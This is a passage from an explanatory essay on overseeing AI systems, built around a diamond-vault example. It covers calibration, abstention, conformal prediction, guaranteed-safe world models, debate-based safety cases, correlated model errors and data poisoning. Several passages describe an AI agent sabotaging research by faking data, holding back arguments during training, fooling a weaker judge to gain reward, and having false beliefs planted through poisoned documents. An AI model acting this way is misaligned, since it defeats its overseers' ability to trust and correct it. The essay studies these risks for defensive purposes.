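More expensive checks reduce this problem. The company could choose 3,000 of its 10,000 vaults at random and send a jeweler to each for $3 million. If 100 vaults held fakes that the company couldn't detect itself, the jewelers would find about 30 on average, and the company would learn that its AI's estimate of 1 in 10,000 was far too low. So a sampling bound can cover questions that the owner can't check, as long as someone else can. It can't cover a fake that fools the jewelers, or a plan whose effects no expert understands. It also gives little assurance against thieves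 who look for the cases that the AI gets wrong, as KataGo's attackers did.

### Calibration

A sampling bound gives one error rate for a whole class of questions, but the owner wants to know how confident to be that the diamond is still there tonight. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, about 90% of the claims that it assigns a 90% probability are true.

Developers can encourage calibration with a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability she actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score. If the model reports a probability q, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the claim is true and q² when it is false. A model that believes the probability is p expects an average penalty of

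p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p.

Some natural-looking penalties don't work this way. Suppose a model believes a stone has a 70% chance of being real. The table compares the Brier score with a simpler penalty, the distance between the report and the outcome (1 for real, 0 for fake).

| Reported chance that the stone is real | Average Brier penalty | Average distance penalty |
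|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score favors the honest report of 70%, while the distance penalty favors claiming to be certain.

A scoring rule works only where someone learns the outcome. Training on many scored questions can bring the model's probabilities closer to how often the outcomes actually occur. Even then, the model may be well calibrated overall but fail seriously on rare questions.

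Suppose a model gives a 99% probability of "real" to each of 100,000 diamonds, and 1,000 of them are fake. Its calibration looks perfect. But 500 of the diamonds come from a dealer who sells a new synthetic stone, and 200 of those are fake, so the model should have given them a probability of 60%. Its overconfidence about them doesn't show in the overall figures because it is slightly underconfident about the other 99,500, of which only 800 are fake.

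Training rewards the model only slightly for correcting this. Changing its estimate for the dealer's stones to 60% would lower its average Brier penalty only from 0.0099 to 0.0091. The company could calculate calibration for each dealer separately, but it would first have to suspect that dealers mattered.

Calibration helps most when a model lacks knowledge, because a calibrated model that can't tell two outcomes apart gives odds that reflect its uncertainty. It also limits how many of the model's confident beliefs are false, but doesn't identify which ones. Calibration doesn't detect confused concepts either. For example, the hospital AI could learn well-calibrated odds of a virus from air quality alone.

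### Declining to answer

In *selective answering*, a system answers only when it is confident enough and declines otherwise. The idea is much older than language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems.

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores nothing. A model with confidence p expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer when

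p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

Having a model decline to answer below a chosen confidence threshold works only if its confidence is calibrated. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model with uncalibrated confidence isn't really applying that threshold, however often it declines.

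*Conformal prediction* uses past cases with known answers to choose a cutoff. It gives a guarantee even with a modest number of cases, without assuming that the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose the company has 99 vaults that jewelers have already inspected, and the possible answers are "real", "glass" and "synthetic".

1. For each vault, calculate how surprised the model was by the truth, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
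2. Sort the 99 surprises and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new vault, list every answer whose surprise would be no higher than 0.7, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

If the new vault comes from the same process as the old ones, its surprise is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, and whenever it does, the list includes the true answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, though its lists will then tend to be long.

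The 90% is an average over all vaults, so it may not hold if the company lets the system answer only when its list contains one option. If half the lists contain one option, and the longer lists always include the truth, the single answers could be wrong 20% of the time.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to free-form questions, where the possible answers can't all be listed. The adapted method guarantees both how often the model will answer and how likely its answers are to be correct. To improve the confidence scores used to decide whether the model should answer, it uses patterns in the model's internal representations to estimate how much the model's knowledge shaped the response. In the experiments, 75% of the answers given were correct, so a mathematically sound guarantee can still allow a quarter of the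 answers to be wrong.

The guarantee also fails if new cases come from a different process. Suppose the lists include the truth for 91% of ordinary vaults but only 10% of those with a new synthetic stone. When 1% of vaults have the new stone, the lists include the truth for just over 90% of all vaults (0.99 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0.10). If thieves spread the stone to 30% of vaults, that rate falls to 67%, although neither the model nor the cutoff has changed. The company could correct for this if it knew how common the new stone had become, but it can't tell that from the footage.

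Declining to answer therefore protects mainly against ignorance that the model can detect. A model will still answer if it is confidently wrong, or if it has a confused concept and the confusion doesn't lower its confidence.

### How well current models recognize their ignorance

Models have become much better at this since late 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on factual questions, adding a point for a correct answer, subtracting a point for a wrong one, and giving nothing for declining. Under the formula above, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Scores range from −100 to 100, and only three leading models scored above zero.

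The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering partially, when it doesn't answer correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. That means GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon answered more questions correctly than its rivals but had a hallucination rate of 88%.

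In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on this version, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answers about 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

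When Carbon gives an answer, it is wrong about 7% of the time, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1, which gets more questions right overall. Carbon is the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

There is also evidence that models use their confidence when they decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older model, first answered multiple-choice questions and could decline to answer in a later phase. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would decline, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of other predictors, such as the question's difficulty.

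Developers can train a model to answer when it knows a fact and decline when it doesn't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a language model called Beam was rewarded for doing this. This training made up only about 3% of Beam's reinforcement learning. Confident errors fell as training progressed, while accuracy on the questions Beam knew stayed about the same, so it hadn't simply learned to decline everything. Other training can weaken this ability. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that training models to reason makes them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

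These tests mostly use facts that the testers already know. *PhantomBench* partly avoids this by asking about concepts that don't exist, so the right response is always to admit ignorance. Models' behavior on these questions was a good guide to their behavior on rare real concepts. A tester could use this approach to look for bluffing in fields where nobody knows the answers, but it wouldn't reveal false beliefs about things that do exist, such as the weight limit of the pedestal's alarm.

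### Proving safety from an explicit world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a different kind of guarantee, in which developers write down a picture of the world separately and prove that the AI's actions are safe if that picture is right. A *guaranteed safe* AI system, in their terms, has three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. It has to represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability.
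- The **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

For a vault, the world model might include the claim that no portable tool cuts more than 5 mm of glass per minute. The glass is 60 mm thick, so a thief needs at least 12 minutes to cut through it. If the AI's plan always brings guards within 10 minutes, the verifier can prove that nobody will get through before the guards arrive. The proof covers every tool and technique within the limit, so it doesn't require predicting what the thief will do.

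But if someone invents a tool that cuts 8 mm per minute, the thief is through in seven and a half. The proof contains no mistake, and the diamond is gone. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model needs its own evidence of accuracy, and they show how its errors add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

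(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 per hour. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, this guarantees only a 42% probability of safety. To reach 99%, ε has to be about 1 in 870,000. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take about 2.6 million hours without an error. The company's 10,000 vaults would accumulate those hours in 11 days, but only errors that somebody noticed would count, and the record wouldn't cover tools that thieves hadn't started using.

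How far people can check the world model depends on how its developers build it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a black-box simulator, such as ARC's predictor. Level 2 is a learned distribution over causal models, like the one the Scientist AI aims for. At level 3, human experts audit every causal model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

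The move from level 1 to level 3 matters most for ELK. People would have to elicit a black-box simulator's assumptions about cutting tools before they could check them, whereas in an audited model they can read an assumption such as "5 mm per minute" and ask a toolmaker whether it is right.

An audited model deals well with uncertainty that the people who write it recognize, because they can allow for a wide range of possibilities. An expert may also catch a confident false belief that would have stayed hidden inside a neural network. Because people choose the model's concepts, they avoid an ontology mismatch with the machine, but they can still choose the wrong concepts. For example, doctors who believed that bad air caused disease could have written and audited a world model based on that theory, and a verifier could have used it to prove that opening a window makes a ward safe.

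### Objections and replies

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson makes a related case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software for program faults, but this did not verify the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

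Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the threats that matter most. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, researchers would need to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good model, researchers would need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting the exact temperature. She also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a cautious backup system when they diverge.

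A critic who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape comments under her article that such monitoring is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, since the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. But the monitor can detect only errors that affect what it observes, so it would notice a temperature of 60 degrees but miss a perfect counterfeit. His other complaint is harder to answer. He calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible, and asks for a demonstration.

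Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated, dangerous plan would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but it shows only that the AI could have such a picture. People would still need to elicit it in a form they could audit.

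### The work in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed and Ammann now directs. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he canceled the plan to train specialized AI for this work because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

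The program moved the £18 million set aside for that training into software tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects are receiving £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. An earlier American defense project showed that verified software could withstand determined attackers, even on a helicopter. A program's code also largely determines what it does, so the world model is less likely to be wrong. For the same reason, success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that anyone can write a trustworthy model of thieves, diamonds or the human body.

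Ammann's updated program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, still includes scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy among its longer-term goals. She writes that verification in these fields may have to aim for "consistency" instead of "correctness". Checking for consistency would expose contradictions between a model's parts, but it could miss a false theory that has none, such as one that blames every outbreak on bad air.

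## Building oversight on elicitation and accuracy together

An honest report and a bound on a model's mistakes each give a vault's owner only part of what they need, so an oversight scheme has to combine them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how much such a combination has to establish. It outlines a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

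### A safety case built on debate

The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacenter with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacenter. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

To train against this, the developer has two copies of the model debate whether an answer is right. One copy, Alice, breaks the answer into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, gives each claim a probability. A model trained to imitate human judges decides the outcome, which determines the copies' rewards.

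Buhl and colleagues define honesty as "outputting correct answers", which is what Friedl and colleagues call truthfulness. Their argument therefore has to cover belief error as well as report error. It rests on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game. This mainly concerns honesty, because the agent might hold back winning arguments so that training can't reinforce them.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives mostly correct answers. This concerns both honesty and accuracy.
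3. The error rate doesn't rise much during deployment. This also concerns both. An agent might have behaved well only because it was in training, or it might meet new questions that it sincerely gets wrong. The developer keeps holding debates about the agent's work and retraining it on the results.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Here the cause of an error doesn't matter, because Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much harm as a malicious agent could arrange.

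Accuracy depends most on the second claim. Since nobody can check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this procedure, and that the procedure's results are mostly true.

A false belief can get through at either step. Suppose Alice and Bob have both learned the misprinted weight limit for the pedestal's alarm. The full procedure would include the objection that the manufacturer has corrected the manual, but Bob has no reason to raise it. If the judges share the false belief, even the full procedure may fail. Buhl and colleagues expect that reliable human judgment will be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They also worry that a model may know some things only from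 patterns in many examples and be unable to defend them step by step.

### Objections and later results

The debate rules in the safety case were still unpublished when it appeared. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed simpler rules with a stronger guarantee. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on a subject support her claim, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her.

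If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. But the proof defines correctness by human judgment, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the judges also make.

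In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help, but debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Even after debate, the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

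Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. Some debates gave one side longer arguments, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, since the researchers kept only changes that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

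The best evidence for the second claim comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers trained a model on math problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The researchers had to limit the critic's word count because in early trials it won almost every case by writing at length. Math is also a favorable test, since a critic can find an error by redoing the calculation.

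*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), later co-written by three of the safety case's four authors, argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without any intent to deceive. For example, ten papers might each suggest that the next model is safe but all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Honest reporting doesn't fix this, and the paper says that debate has no good way to combine such evidence.

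*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases often justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use them to manage risks throughout a system's life. Managing risks this way matters for a vault's AI, which will encounter new tools, manuals and thieves after the company installs it.

### Corroboration

A company can reduce the effect of belief errors by asking a second model and going ahead only if both approve. If each model is wrong on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64%. But if the second model is also wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 4%.

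Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

With two error rates of 8%, this is 0.0064 + 0.0736ρ, which reaches 4% when ρ is about 0.46. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the same average correlation between 15 models on a mix of fairly easy questions. The models came from nine families of developers and included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For planning, 4% is therefore a much better guide than 0.64%.

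*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier and larger comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

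Adding more models soon stops helping. On 3.3% of the questions, all 15 of Chen's models were wrong, and in a larger test, all 67 models missed the same 5.2% of math problems. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops, estimates that the 21 verdicts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still did better than any single judge. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

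Reading the models' internal states doesn't make their errors independent either. Gorbett and colleagues compared the written answers of 15 open models with probes of their internal states. After matching how often the two methods accepted claims, they found that both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers and 9.1% according to the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but made little difference to how often both were wrong.

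Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the truth. If two models both accept "the alarm tolerates 4 kg" and "the alarm does not tolerate 4 kg", they must share an error. But two models that rely on the misprinted manual would both accept the first statement and reject the second, so the check would miss their mistake.

A company therefore has to measure how often its models fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write and test software, advises repeating this measurement whenever a model changes, because models from different vendors often share training data. A check that uses different evidence may help more than another model. For example, someone can test a spare alarm with a 4 kg weight without relying on the manual, and a jeweler can examine a stone directly instead of through the camera.

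Corroboration also blocks more harmless proposals. If two models each wrongly reject 8% of harmless proposals, and half of each model's errors are shared with the other, requiring both to approve blocks 12% of harmless proposals.

### Protecting the evidence

An honest model reports what its evidence has led it to believe, so someone who controls the evidence can control the report. A thief might try to plant a false belief in the model by posting false corrections to the alarm's manual. Researchers have already planted false beliefs in models using generated documents.

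Repetition makes this worse. Suppose one notice giving the limit as 5 kg multiplies the odds of 5 kg over 3 kg by five. Three independent notices would multiply them by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the thief wrote all three, they should count as one, but a model that can't tell where they came from may become almost certain of a falsehood. It would then honestly report a high probability, and a better reporter wouldn't help because the model would have no more accurate belief to report.

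The same attack can defeat corroboration. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that poisoned data in a shared collection can affect every model that learns from it. Two vetting models could both read the thief's notices and approve the same dangerous change.

The company can make such attacks harder by recording where each document came from and counting copies from one source only once. It can digitally sign sensor readings so that any changes made in transit can be detected. It should also stop the AI that proposes actions from editing the records that the vetting models read. These measures don't correct honest mistakes in the sources, such as the manufacturer's misprint, so the company still needs to test some important facts for itself.

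### A cautious default

Models can learn to say when they don't know, but this protects the owner only if it changes what happens next. Buhl and colleagues build this into their scheme, whose rules return no answer when small changes in the probabilities could alter a debate's result. They describe the rules as safe for all questions but useful only for the stable ones. They also suggest that a scheme aiming only for honesty might not need this stability, which would be one practical advantage of asking for what the model believes instead of the truth.

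The company has to choose the default for each kind of decision. If the vetting model isn't sure whether a new display case is too heavy, leaving the old case in place is probably safe. If it isn't sure whether the noise in the wall is a drill, the safe response is to call the guards. A thief may be able to confuse the model deliberately, so the default should never unlock a door or turn off a camera.

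Someone also has to review the cases where the model answers "unknown". If the vaults generate 10,000 proposals a day and the model gives that answer on 5% of them, people have 500 to review. A team with time to examine only 100 properly may start approving the rest without much thought, which would defeat the purpose of the company's cautious rule even if the model is honest.

### Decisions that someone can reverse

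A default doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong, so the company also has to limit the damage from mistakes. Buhl and colleagues require a *low-stakes* setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a little damage before the developer retrains the system. If a wrong decision costs at most $1,000 and the company reviews the results after every 50 decisions, it can lose at most $50,000 between reviews.

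This limit holds only if the review reveals the mistake while it can still be undone, so this kind of oversight is suitable only for decisions where that will happen. Moving a diamond to the wrong vault is easy to reverse, unlike recutting it. Accepting a counterfeit from a dealer may be reversible in principle, but the company will keep buying counterfeits if nobody notices.

The risk also depends on whether errors cluster in the same run. As an invented example, suppose the research agent takes 500 actions per run, 1% of its actions are wrong on average, and 20 wrong actions in a run would ruin the research. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But if a false belief about how to read its data makes the agent get everything wrong in one run out of 100, and it makes no errors in the other 99, the average is still 1% and the chance of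 ruin is one in 100. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacenter partly to prevent the agent from coordinating its errors between runs, but a false belief stored in the model would survive every reset.

They accept that the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. No review could undo the takeover that worried ARC most. In such cases, an honest approval is not enough reason to go ahead, though an honest warning is a good reason to stop.

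### An allowance for error

Suppose one AI proposes changes to the company's vaults, such as moving a display case or adjusting an alarm, and another model vets them. The company will accept one harmful approval in every 1,000 proposals. It expects 20 of those proposals to be harmful, so the system can approve at most 5% of the harmful ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

If the vetting model wrongly believes that 8% of the harmful proposals are safe, those mistakes alone produce 1.6 harmful approvals per 1,000, so even perfect elicitation couldn't meet the target.

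The company adds a second model with the same error rate and requires both to approve. If half of their belief errors overlap, both models misjudge 4% of the harmful proposals, which uses 0.8 of the allowance. That leaves 0.2, or 1% of the harmful proposals, for report error, where at least one model recognized the harm but both approved.

Now suppose that experts could establish the harm in 16 of the 20 proposals if they had enough time, and that nobody could do so in the other four. If the error rates are the same for both groups, the allowance divides like this:

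| Harmful approvals per 1,000 proposals | From belief error | From report error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that experts can establish | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Harm that nobody can establish | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| All harmful proposals | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The company can test the system on harms that experts can establish today. It can mix 1,000 proposals that experts know to be harmful with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones the system approves. For the company to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the system can approve no more than 38. The plan's estimate is 50 approvals, 40 from belief error and 10 from report error, so the system would very probably fail. If the models honestly reported doubt about half of the 40, and the company sent those to a person who rejected them, the expected number would fall to 30 and the system would usually pass.

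To decide what to fix, the company also needs to know how much of the total is belief error and how much is report error. The evidence for that split would be weaker than the evidence for the total, because testers would have to find out what the models believed.

A system that passes can still miss the target later. If the share of harmful proposals rises from 2% to 10%, a system that approves 5% of them will let through five harmful proposals per 1,000 reviewed, up from one. That number could also rise if the AI making the proposals learns which harmful ones the vetting models tend to approve.

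The table's allowance for harms that nobody can establish rests entirely on the assumption that the models judge and report these cases as well as the others. If the models approve half of these four cases per 1,000, they make two harmful approvals, twice the whole target. Two human simulators might approve all four, because people see nothing wrong with them. Solving ELK would remove the report error, but the company still wouldn't know how often both models sincerely believed that a harmful action was safe.

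The company could depend less on this assumption by requiring a cautious default for any change to the cameras, the records or the diamond itself, whatever the models report. Suppose this rule blocks nine in ten of the harmful proposals that nobody can recognize. Then 0.4 per 1,000 remain, and the company can assume that the models approve all of them. If the models approve 3% of the other harmful proposals, those add 0.48, for a total of 0.88 per 1,000.

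A test in which the system approved 60 of 2,000 known harmful proposals would be just enough to support this plan with 95% confidence. But the company would still have to assume that only about four proposals in 1,000 have harms that nobody can establish, and that its rules block most of those proposals. It can't confirm either assumption by counting, because nobody can recognize the cases.
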